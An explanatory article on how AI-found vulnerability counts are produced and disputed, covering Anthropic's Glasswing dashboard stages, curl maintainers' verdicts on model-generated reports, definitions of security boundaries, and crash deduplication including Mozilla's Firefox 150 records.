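# Vulnerability Counts as Evidence of AI Cyber Capability

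## How a model's report becomes a published number

A vulnerability count is a tally of the security flaws that a person, a program or an AI model has found in software. AI developers publish these counts as evidence of how capable their models are at cybersecurity, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders. Counts for the same programme can differ widely. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, keeps a public dashboard of the flaws those models have found in open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). For 2 November 2026, it listed 37,966 findings and 629 patched vulnerabilities. Both figures are correct, but they count different stages of a process that includes checking, reporting and repair. A developer, a journalist or a critic can take a headline figure from any of these stages.

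### Bugs, vulnerabilities and the people who label them

A bug is any defect in software. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone violate the software's intended security, for instance by reading private files without permission or crashing the server. An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's goal.

A flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video, illustrates all three terms. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice of a video frame each block of pixels belongs to, and it uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". But a frame could have enough slices that one of them was actually number 65,535. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model that found the flaw, dates the bug to 2003. It became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers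 reorganised the code in a way that let a malicious video make FFmpeg write outside its allotted memory. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build a working exploit from it.

The maintainer, who looks after the project, often as a volunteer, decides what to do about a flaw. A maintainer who accepts a report can fix the flaw quietly or publish an advisory, a public notice of the vulnerability. An advisory on GitHub, a site that hosts code, carries a GHSA (GitHub Security Advisory) identifier. Separately, a flaw may get a CVE record, an entry with a unique identifier in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. Only authorised organisations, called CNAs, assign CVE identifiers, and a CNA is often the software's own maker. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some ship a fix without one, so a real, repaired vulnerability can have no identifier.

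Severity is usually scored from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but Anthropic's dashboard uses the labels critical, high, medium and low. According to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), up to three parties assign them. Claude rates each finding during its first analysis, an outside security firm rates it if the firm reviews it, and the maintainer may rate it later, usually in an advisory. Outside firms have reviewed about a sixth of the findings, so any claim about the severity of all the findings has to rest mostly on Claude's own ratings.

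### Project Glasswing and the parties to it

Most of the figures in dispute come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had decided not to release to the public, to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The partners look for flaws in their own systems, while Anthropic scans open-source projects. The dashboard covers only Anthropic's open-source work. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that flaws a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly patches in its own products never appear there, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part.

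Nearly everyone who supplies a number has a stake in it. Anthropic sells access to its models, and a large count is good advertising for them. The six security firms that review findings work under contract to Anthropic. Maintainers have to deal with every report, right or wrong, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

The most persistent outside tracker is VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Its researcher Patrick Garrity searches CVE records, advisories and changes to the Linux kernel for flaws credited to Anthropic. By 9 November he had found 442 CVE records, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity accepts that AI tools are valuable for finding flaws but argues that Anthropic's published figures do not reconcile. The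 post ends by inviting readers to try VulnCheck's products. Cornelißen seems right that this commercial interest does not make VulnCheck's numbers wrong, though it helps explain the sharp tone.

### From candidate to patch

A finding starts as a report written by the model. In the set-up Carlini and colleagues describe, the project runs in a container with no internet connection, and Claude receives a short prompt, essentially a request to find a security vulnerability. Claude reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to test the guess. It then either concludes that no bug exists or writes a report with a proof of concept, an input that demonstrates the flaw. The researchers point each copy of the model at a different file so that the copies don't all find the same bug, starting with the files Claude has ranked as most promising. A final copy reads each report and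 judges whether the bug is real and interesting.

Anthropic calls the results candidates, which its glossary defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any triage. Triage means checking whether a finding is real, new and serious. The definition leaves unclear whether candidates include reports that the model rejected in its own last check. On 2 November there were 37,966 candidates.

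An outside firm may review a candidate before it reaches a maintainer. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether the bug is real, rates its severity and writes a report. The firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 of them valid. Anthropic publishes that ratio, 94.2%, as its true positive rate. Valid findings include real bugs that someone had already reported and ones the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers after review. Part of the gap exists because, according to Anthropic, it and the firms have confirmed many bugs that they have not had the capacity to report.

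Other findings go straight to maintainers without the independent check, in some cases because the maintainers have asked for everything. Anthropic made this a regular service in October 2026, and *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as an optional fast track for projects that want reports as soon as a scan produces them. Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received, 3,225 (63%) were sent this way. Anthropic notes that these may include false positives, but its summary sentence on the same page calls all 5,087 reports "vulnerabilities", even though no outside reviewer had yet confirmed most of them.

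Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports. Anthropic counts any response as an acknowledgment, so a reply that rejects the report would count. Maintainers had patched 629, meaning that a fix landed after the report was sent, whether or not the maintainer replied. Users may not have installed those fixes. Anthropic also counted 733 identifiers, made up of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. That total can exceed the number of patches because one finding may have both kinds of identifier, and an identifier may exist before the fix does.

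Anthropic opened the dashboard on 22 May 2026. Three outside accounts preserve its early figures: *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), an Oracle engineer's message to a security mailing list; *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security, 2026); and *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity).

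| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, total | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Identifiers | 88 | 733 |

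The choice of stage affects the trend as well as the total. Candidates grew by about 65% in just over five months, while patches grew more than sixfold. Over the same period, the share of reports that maintainers had answered fell from 91% to 71%. The figures in the bottom row are not directly comparable, because in May Anthropic counted patched findings that had an identifier, whereas in November it counted the identifiers themselves, across all findings. Three totals, including the number of reports to maintainers, were lower in November than in October because Anthropic had discovered that many reported findings duplicated its other findings and stopped counting the duplicates.

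Patches also lag behind discoveries because, under the usual industry convention, which Anthropic follows, the finder keeps a flaw private for 90 days to give the maintainer time to fix it and users time to update. A small number of patches soon after launch was therefore weak evidence that the flaws were not real. The number may also be too low because when a maintainer fixes a flaw without an advisory, Anthropic has to notice the fix itself, and it uses Claude to look for such fixes.

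### The headline claims

Since February 2026 Anthropic and its partners have drawn public claims from several of these stages.

- In February Anthropic announced more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found. This was a count of validated findings: according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, a member of Anthropic's staff or an outside researcher had checked each one. Anthropic described three of them. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, wrote on 20 February that none of the three appeared to have a CVE record.

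- On 7 April, at the launch of Glasswing, the claim was "thousands" of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. These were largely candidates, with severities that the model had assigned. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand, and Carlini and colleagues projected from those to the rest, while conceding that they could not be certain of the severities. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities.

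- Later in April Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, stated that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes the statement, and Willison (2026) attributes it to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. This is a count of fixes, and it came from the software's own maker.

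- On 22 May Anthropic claimed more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The progress report that contains the claim, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), credits them to Anthropic and about 50 partners together in one place and to the partners alone in another. The number does not come from the dashboard, and the report does not break it down by partner or by stage. For one partner, the internet company Cloudflare, it does give a breakdown by severity: 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high or critical.

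- In the same report Anthropic gave the figure of 23,019 candidates from more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of these high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed 1,094, or 62.4%, as real and as high or critical. Anthropic applied that share to all 6,202 and said it was on track for nearly 3,900 such vulnerabilities, a figure that is a projection and belongs to no stage.

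- In October the number of candidates passed 29,000, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By 2 November it was 37,966.

People who repeat a number also sometimes attach it to the wrong stage. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, and 281 projects had received reports. Help Net Security gave 281 as the number of projects Anthropic had pointed the model at.

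The dashboard's ledger has caused more confusion. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can check it against the details once Anthropic publishes them. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, subtracts the duplicates and withdrawn entries and describes the remaining 5,276 as validated, although many reports had gone out with no independent review. VulnCheck treats all 7,349 as "made public", although outsiders cannot learn the project or the type of bug until the disclosure period ends. It also takes its count of fixes from the ledger, so it gives 217 instead of 629. Anthropic's own vocabulary contributes to some of this confusion. When Anthropic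 says it has "disclosed" a vulnerability, it means that it has told the maintainer, not the public, as Coopersmith noted in May.

### What the counts are supposed to prove

Anthropic had a good reason to start counting new flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had come close to the top score on most of the benchmarks they used. They also say that in tests built on known vulnerabilities, a model may simply remember the answer from its training data. A model cannot have memorised a zero-day, a flaw that the software's developers did not know about, if nobody had described it.

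This is a sound argument that a discovery is genuine, but the headlines rely on a further inference, that a model that found *N* vulnerabilities has capability *C*. *N* could be 37,966, 6,009 or 629, depending on the stage. It could also be too low, because it leaves out what the partners found in their own products and, at the later stages, whatever still awaits a reviewer or a patch. *N* also depends on effort as well as skill. Anthropic ran its search on the operating system OpenBSD a thousand times, at a total cost of just under $20,000, and found one serious flaw and several dozen lesser ones. Fewer runs with the same model would presumably have found less.

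The capability, *C*, is just as unsettled. It might mean finding ordinary flaws quickly and cheaply, finding flaws that experts would miss, or turning flaws into working attacks, and a count that supports one of these may be no evidence for another. For example, The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Mozilla said it had seen no bug among them that an elite human researcher could not have found. The count is good evidence of speed and volume, but by Mozilla's account it is not evidence that the model finds flaws the best researchers would miss.

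## When a bug counts as a vulnerability

In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 reports of security vulnerabilities to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. The maintainers agreed that 41 described real problems but accepted only five as vulnerabilities. Most of that gap came from a disagreement about what curl is supposed to protect, and from whom, rather than from the model misreading the code.

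### The definition and the boundary behind it

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) comes closest to a standard definition. It defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means that an attacker can read what should be secret, change what should stay the same, or stop the system from working. It also describes a vulnerability as conditions or behaviour that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

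The policy makes the definition hard to apply. It sets the security boundary, the line between what an attacker is assumed to control and what the software must protect. The rules can't draw that line for every product. A web browser has to withstand hostile web pages, whereas a command shell is meant to run whatever its user types.

The written rules settle some general cases and lean towards counting a bug when there is doubt. A condition with no security impact is not a vulnerability. An insecure default setting usually is one, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the defaults is not. Physical attacks don't normally count unless the product is supposed to resist them, for example by deleting its data after several failed logins. In all other cases CNAs should use their judgement, and assign an identifier if they still can't decide after a reasonable effort. If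 a supplier says that its own product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. If the supplier says it has none, the person who reported the flaw can dispute the decision.

Projects differ widely in which bugs they count as vulnerabilities. *not a security issue* (Nesbitt, 2026) compares several. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, does not trust data from the network but does trust the operating system and the developer's own code. Google's Chrome browser excludes attacks by someone who can already run programs on the computer with the user's permissions, because no browser can defend itself against the operating system it runs on.

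curl's disclosure policy lists many problems that the project does not treat as security issues. One is a misleading command line that an attacker tricks someone into running, since the same attacker could trick that person into deleting all their files. Another is using libcurl, the version of curl that other programs build on, in ways its documentation warns against. A bug that lets a malicious server crash curl, and do nothing worse, usually doesn't count either. The project argues that a hostile server can already stall a transfer or flood the client with data, and that applications have to cope with crashes anyway. But the CVE rules give reduced availability as an example of a security impact, so another project could reasonably count the same crash as a vulnerability. The Linux kernel's developers, who define vulnerabilities very broadly, would probably count it.

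### Four verdicts on a finding

Someone who triages a finding can reach one of four verdicts:

- **Vulnerability.** The code is wrong, and the mistake lets an attacker cross the security boundary.
- **Ordinary bug.** The code is wrong, but the mistake gives an attacker nothing that the project promised to withhold.
- **Intended behaviour.** The code does what the report describes, and the project meant it to or has documented the limitation.
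- **Wrong claim.** The code does not do what the report describes.

People use "false positive" for the last of these verdicts, often for the last two, and sometimes for the last three. A false positive rate means little without a list of the verdicts it includes.

### Five reports in May

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), describes the project's first encounter with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the contract but still had no access weeks later, and eventually someone who already had the model ran the scan for him. The report, which arrived on 6 May 2026, covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. The model itself had confirmed them by rechecking the source code for each one.

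Curl's security team spent several hours on the five findings. They accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were shortcomings that the documentation already described. Stenberg calls these false positives, but in the terms used above they were intended behaviour.

The report also listed bugs that the model had classed as not security problems. Stenberg counts about twenty bugs in all, clearly explained and with hardly any false positives. In this small sample, the model was better at finding bugs than at deciding which were vulnerabilities.

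Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. He saw no evidence that it was much better than the AI tools the project had already used, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. But he acknowledges that those tools had already found the easier bugs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry attribute the result to curl's robust security. That explanation seems at least as plausible as Stenberg's, although other researchers were still reporting suspected flaws in curl when he wrote. Finding one vulnerability in some of the most heavily tested C code in existence is weak evidence about what Mythos would find in other code.

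### Forty-five reports in November

In late October a curl maintainer, Max Dymond, enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, Anthropic's fast-track service. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an automated email early on 5 November reported 45 security vulnerabilities, of which the scanner had rated one medium and 44 low. The scanner listed another 23 findings as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet assessed when Stenberg published his account.

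The maintainers accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including the one that the scanner had rated medium. They judged 36 to be bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three not to be bugs. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have replaced correct code in curl with a version that introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

| Curl's verdict | Mythos Preview, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
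|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability (all low severity) | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or documented behaviour | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong claim | 0 | 1 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

Only 11.1% of the November reports described vulnerabilities, but 91.1% described real problems. Garrity cites the May result, in which five reported vulnerabilities became one, to support his doubts about Anthropic's true positive rate, which stood at 91.4% at the time. But a reviewer could correctly score the November reports at 91% by counting every real problem as valid, or at 11% by applying curl's policy.

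Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He notes that 80% of OSS Scanner's reports turned out to be just bugs, compared with about 43% of the other vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026. Some of that difference may be to the scanner's credit, because having few worthless reports leaves room for a larger share of real bugs. But having few worthless reports can't explain why the scanner's share of confirmed vulnerabilities was also below the year's average. Stenberg cautions, however, that curl had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability.

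### Curl's changed threshold

Curl rates vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical. "Low" means a flaw is very hard or unlikely to trigger. The security team also has an informal grade, "lower than LOW", for problems so improbable that they get no CVE record. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) describes one such problem that went to appeal.

When curl connects to a secure website, it checks that the site's certificate matches the name in the address. A certificate for *.example.com covers names such as www.example.com, but because of a bug, curl also accepted it for .example.com, with nothing before the dot. An impostor could in theory have exploited this, but their site would still have needed a matching certificate. Somebody would also normally have had to add the name to the victim's computer first, because the internet's naming system does not allow it. The curl project fixed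 the bug on 8 December 2025 and refused to assign it a CVE identifier.

The reporter appealed to MITRE, which runs the CVE programme. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026. It upheld the decision on 24 June, saying that the attack required a privileged attacker who was already on the machine.

That argument concerns the security boundary, while Stenberg's own case rests more on the low probability of harm and the work that CVE records create. He accepts that issues of this kind may carry a minuscule risk, but curl has around thirty billion installations, and every CVE record creates work for security teams worldwide. This is a sensible reason not to raise an alarm, but it doesn't address whether an attacker could cross the boundary, and the CVE definition sets no minimum probability.

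By the autumn, curl's maintainers were receiving more reports than they could comfortably handle. Since 26 October, curl has required people to submit low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that the label for a rejected report covers both flaws with no security risk and flaws whose risk falls below "low". He has said that he personally aims to decline more reports of flaws that hurt no actual users, and he complains in particular about AI models that combine options in ways no real program is likely to. The project had considered ignoring low-severity reports altogether, but it expected that reporters would appeal and someone else would then assign the identifiers.

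OSS Scanner's 45 reports arrived ten days after the new procedure began, so some of the 36 judged "just a bug" might have been rated "low" in the spring. At the earlier average, about 19 of the reports would have been just bugs, so the stricter threshold would have to account for the other 17 to explain the whole difference. That is unlikely, since Stenberg describes the shift as slight, but the 11% is still not strictly comparable with rates from earlier in the year. The maintainers also have an interest in the outcome, as Stenberg openly acknowledges, because an ordinary bug makes less work for them than a vulnerability does.

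The five flaws from November were minor, but in September Luna Tong of Anthropic had used OSS Scanner to find what Stenberg calls one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. It could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it, though only under conditions that are hard to meet. The curl project rated the flaw's severity high and brought its next release forward by two weeks. In a tally of vulnerabilities, it counts once, the same as each of the November flaws.

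### Invented preconditions

A report can describe the code accurately and still wrongly call a bug a vulnerability, because the attack it describes requires the attacker to have already broken in. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, by the developer defnull, gives several examples from reports defnull received.

One report concerns cookies, the small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. The website signs each cookie with a secret key so that it can detect tampering, then reads the cookie with cPickle, a Python tool that will run code hidden in the data it loads. According to the report, an attacker who obtained the key could forge a cookie and take over the server. This is true, but the signature is only meant to stop people who don't have the key. The breach would be the theft of the key, and the report doesn't explain how that would happen.

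The design is still open to criticism, because a safer data format would limit the damage from a stolen key. defnull accepts that a real bug deserves a fix if it makes another common bug drastically worse, but thinks such a bug usually doesn't need a CVE record.

Every attack has preconditions, so their presence alone can't determine whether a bug is a vulnerability. It helps to compare what the attacker needs at the start with what the attacker has at the end. The upload flaw that Tong found has many preconditions, including that the victim uploads about 135 kilobytes of data and that the computer's memory is laid out in a particular way. But the attacker starts with only a server, which curl does not trust, and ends up running code on someone else's machine. In the cookie example, by contrast, the attacker starts with the one secret that protects the system.

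defnull recommends asking for a proof of concept that demonstrates the whole attack in realistic circumstances. In defnull's experience, AI tools invent preconditions most often when someone explicitly asks them to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. That is one developer's impression, with no figures behind it. It is relevant here because Anthropic's prompt for Mythos Preview was essentially such a request, although another copy of the model then checked each report.

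### Two hard cases

Some findings are hard to classify even for people who agree on the definition, such as a crash that only the program's own user can cause. In May 2026 Nesbitt ran a couple of AI-assisted scanners on curl. One found that curl handles the parts of a web form with a function that can call itself without limit. The scanner built a 150,000-line configuration file that made curl run out of memory for the nested calls and crash.

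Normally the person who runs curl also writes that file, so causing the crash is not an attack on anyone. The scanner itself classified the crash as a quality bug for this reason, after checking curl's disclosure policy. The case is less clear if a website runs curl and lets visitors choose how many parts the form has. A stranger could then crash part of the site. This would probably still count as a bug under curl's policy, because it causes nothing worse than a crash, but the website's owner might well consider it a vulnerability in the website.

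Nesbitt found less noise in the curl results than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy. The comparison is informal, but it suggests that a model's count depends partly on whether its harness gives it the project's rules. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, describes a similar approach in *Security scanning at Foundation scale*. It has begun to write threat models, which describe who might attack a program and what the attacker controls, so that AI scans have enough context to produce results worth reading.

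The other kind of hard case is a missing check that the surrounding code makes harmless. defnull received a report about an internal function that converts raw bytes into text and does not handle the error when the bytes are invalid. The proof of concept called this function directly, bypassing the safeguards that normally surround it. The report did not show that anyone could trigger the error from outside. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software written in the Erlang family of languages, explicitly excludes functions that a developer has marked as internal from the supported security boundary. By that standard, the missing check is at most a bug.

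A harmless bug may become a vulnerability later. The old FFmpeg bug became one only when programmers reorganised the code around it. A project may therefore be wise to fix a missing check even when it would be wrong to count it as a vulnerability.

Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability can also depend on the documentation. AI scanners often report that a function does not do what its documentation says, and Nesbitt suggests asking whether the documentation included a security guarantee. A function that stops the program after an error, when it should return an empty value, just has a bug. But if a function is documented as making strangers' text safe to display on a web page and fails to do so, the failure is a vulnerability because other programmers rely on that guarantee. In curl's case in May, three findings did not count as vulnerabilities because the project had already warned its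 users about the behaviour in its documentation.

### When "just a bug" is the wrong verdict

Attackers have exploited flaws that a software maker had dismissed. Ivanti sells VPN appliances, which let employees reach their company's network from outside. On 11 February 2025 it released an update that fixed a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Pounces on Misdiagnosed RCE in Ivanti VPN Appliances* reports that Ivanti had classed the flaw as a "product bug" and published no CVE record. According to a company statement quoted in the article, an attacker could write only numbers and full stops into memory, so Ivanti had concluded that nobody could use the flaw to run code.

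On 3 April Ivanti disclosed the flaw as a critical vulnerability, CVE-2025-22457, which attackers were already exploiting. By then the fix had been available to customers for 51 days, without any public notice that it mattered for security. Rapid7's *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2025-22457 exploited in the wild* (2025) notes that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, linked the attacks to a suspected Chinese group. CERT-EU (2025), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 and warns that it lets an attacker run code without logging in.

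Ivanti's engineers misjudged what an attacker could do with the overflow. They do not seem to have been wrong about the security boundary, since the device existed to keep outsiders out and an outsider could send it the dangerous input. Calling a flaw "just a bug" is fairly safe when an attacker would already need the power the flaw gives, such as the ability to choose which commands the victim runs. It is much less safe when the reason is that nobody has thought of a way to use it.

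Curl's 36 bugs may include some of both. Stenberg calls the problems theoretical and unlikely to matter in real use. That is closer to the riskier kind of judgement, so one or two could still turn out to be vulnerabilities. Curl has made such mistakes easier to correct than Ivanti did, because all 45 reports are public and the project will reconsider a verdict if someone makes a convincing case. Attackers can read the reports too, and curl had not yet dealt with eleven of the bugs when Stenberg described them.

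## When several reports describe one flaw

People who agree on which findings are vulnerabilities can still disagree about how many there are. One flaw can cause thousands of crashes, and several people, or several copies of one model, can each report it. Counting flaws therefore requires deciding when two reports describe the same one.

### Five units of counting

A photo viewer might use three separate functions to read the title, author and comment in each photo file. All three pass the text to a shared helper, which copies it into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, so longer text overflows into neighbouring memory. A tester runs the program on random files, and 900 of them make it crash. The developer then adds one length check to the helper, and all 900 crashes stop.

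| Unit | What counts as one | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | An input that makes the program fail | 900 |
| Code location | A function affected by the flaw | 3 |
| Root cause | A mistake in the code | 1 |
| Fix | A change that removes the mistake | 1 |
| Identifier | A CVE record | 1 |

The last three totals match only because the developer fixed the helper. The developer could also have solved the problem by adding a check to each of the three reading functions, but that would have meant three fixes and perhaps led to three CVE records.

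An AI model can also produce several reports of one flaw, even when each copy of the model starts from a different file, as in Anthropic's set-up. If the three reading functions were in three files, three copies could each report the missing check and describe it differently.

Identifiers don't match findings one to one either. On Anthropic's dashboard, three findings in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, have seven identifiers between them: four CVE records and three GitHub advisories. A finding in the operating system FreeBSD has two CVE records, apparently because the report describes two flaws that an attacker would use together.

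### The "unique crashes" problem

Researchers faced this problem long before language models could find bugs. A fuzzer is a program that tests other programs by feeding them huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. It can produce thousands of crashes in a day, so researchers used shortcuts to guess which crashes had the same cause. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues checked the two most popular shortcuts against the actual bugs.

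One shortcut comes from a widely used fuzzer called AFL, which tracks the route each input takes through the code. AFL counts a crash as "unique" if its route includes a step that no earlier crash took, or lacks a step that all earlier crashes shared. The other, stack hashing, compares the functions that were running when the program crashed, usually the three to five called most recently.

The researchers ran AFL and a newer variant, AFLFast, on an old version of cxxfilt, a small tool that makes the names in compiled C++ programs readable. They collected 57,142 crashing inputs, all "unique" by AFL's test. Programmers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 versions of cxxfilt from its later history and ran every input on every version. If the same fix stopped two inputs from causing an error, they attributed both to the same bug. They also added checks for hidden memory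 errors, in case a bug remained but no longer caused a crash, and read each fix to make sure it repaired only one bug. They had to split one batch of changes into five fixes.

Nine bugs accounted for 57,044 of the "unique" crashes, or more than 6,300 per bug. Stack hashing did much better but still produced 595 groups, about 66 for each bug. It also merged different bugs, as about 16% of the groups contained crashes from more than one. One rare bug, which only two inputs triggered, had no group of its own, so anyone relying on stack hashes would have discarded it as a duplicate.

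The choice of unit also affected how the two fuzzers compared. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰). But it found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.066). This matters more for capability claims than the inflated total does, because counts inflated by the same factor for every tool would still rank the tools correctly, but here the inflation favoured AFLFast. The detailed comparison covers only one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether others would show the same pattern.

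### How practice has changed

Only about a quarter of the 32 earlier papers that Klees and colleagues surveyed had counted bugs directly. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that 71% compared fuzzers by the bugs they discovered. But standard tests were still uncommon. About 61% of the papers used no benchmark, and only 4% used Magma, a collection of real bugs that Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) put together partly because crash counts often overstate the number of bugs.

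Schloegel and colleagues re-examined MemLock, a fuzzer whose developers had relied on "unique" crashes to show that it was better than AFL. On three programs, MemLock did find significantly more of these crashes, but they came from only three bugs, whereas AFL had found four. MemLock's developers had also reported 26 CVE records as evidence of its practical value. Six of these described a single bug in a small JavaScript engine, and the engine's maintainers had never acknowledged it. Counting CVE records instead of crashes can therefore still count one flaw several times.

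Builders of AI systems have tried several ways to handle duplicate reports. The AI Cyber Challenge was a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes one such system, teams earned points for unique vulnerabilities and lost points for submitting several patches for one root cause. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes another system, whose developers showed pairs of crash reports to three language models and treated them as duplicates if at least two of the models agreed. *GPTrace* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to turn crash reports into lists of numbers, then groups the reports whose numbers are similar. Its developers tested it on about 342,000 crashing inputs that came from 54 known bugs.

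The repair system in *PatchIsland* (2026) uses a test much like that of Klees and colleagues. It runs each new crash against the patches it has already written and treats the crash as a duplicate if one of them stops it. This works only if the patches are narrow. A patch that switched off a whole feature would stop every crash in that feature, including crashes with unrelated causes.

Other developers still count something closer to crashes. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models find bugs, scores a model by its number of distinct crash signatures. A signature combines the error type with up to three function names, similar to a stack hash. The benchmark's developers chose signatures because they are stable and need no manual analysis, but acknowledge that one defect can count several times if the model reaches it by different routes. A score of 20 could therefore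 mean 20 bugs or far fewer.

### Firefox 150: 271 bugs and three records

Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview, but its official list of security fixes, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150* (2026), contains only 43 CVE records. Two have much higher CVE numbers than the others, so Mozilla may have added them after the release on 21 April. Only three of the 43 credit Claude by name. Someone who compared 271 with three could easily conclude that Mozilla had exaggerated the count about ninetyfold.

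Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains the difference. Mozilla normally gives each flaw reported by outsiders its own CVE record, but groups flaws found by its own staff into shared records. Firefox 150 had three grouped records, which cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 includes the 271 from Mythos Preview and 45 that Mozilla found with other models, by fuzzing, or by hand. The grouped records credit Mozilla's employees and its fuzzing team, and don't mention Claude.

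The 271 bugs and the three grouped CVE records therefore describe the same work. The three records that name Claude are for separate bugs, which Anthropic's researchers had found with Claude and sent to Mozilla a couple of months earlier. Those three bugs produced three records, while the 271 that Mozilla found with Claude were grouped into another three. The difference depends on who ran the model, not on what it found.

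| What someone might count | Number |
|---|---|
| Security bugs fixed in all Firefox releases in April | 423 |
| Bugs in the three grouped records for Firefox 150 | 316 |
| Bugs found with Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Those of the 271 that Mozilla rated high | 180 |
| CVE records for Firefox 150 | 43 |
| Grouped CVE records | 3 |
| CVE records that credit Claude (for other bugs) | 3 |

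Grouping the bugs also hides differences in their cause and severity. Mozilla sorted them by which versions of its software they affected, so bugs with unrelated causes share a record. All three records are rated "high", although Mozilla rated 80 of the 271 bugs moderate and 11 low. Mozilla is relatively open about these bugs. Some browser makers assign no CVE identifiers to flaws they find themselves, so the same work at another company might have produced no records.

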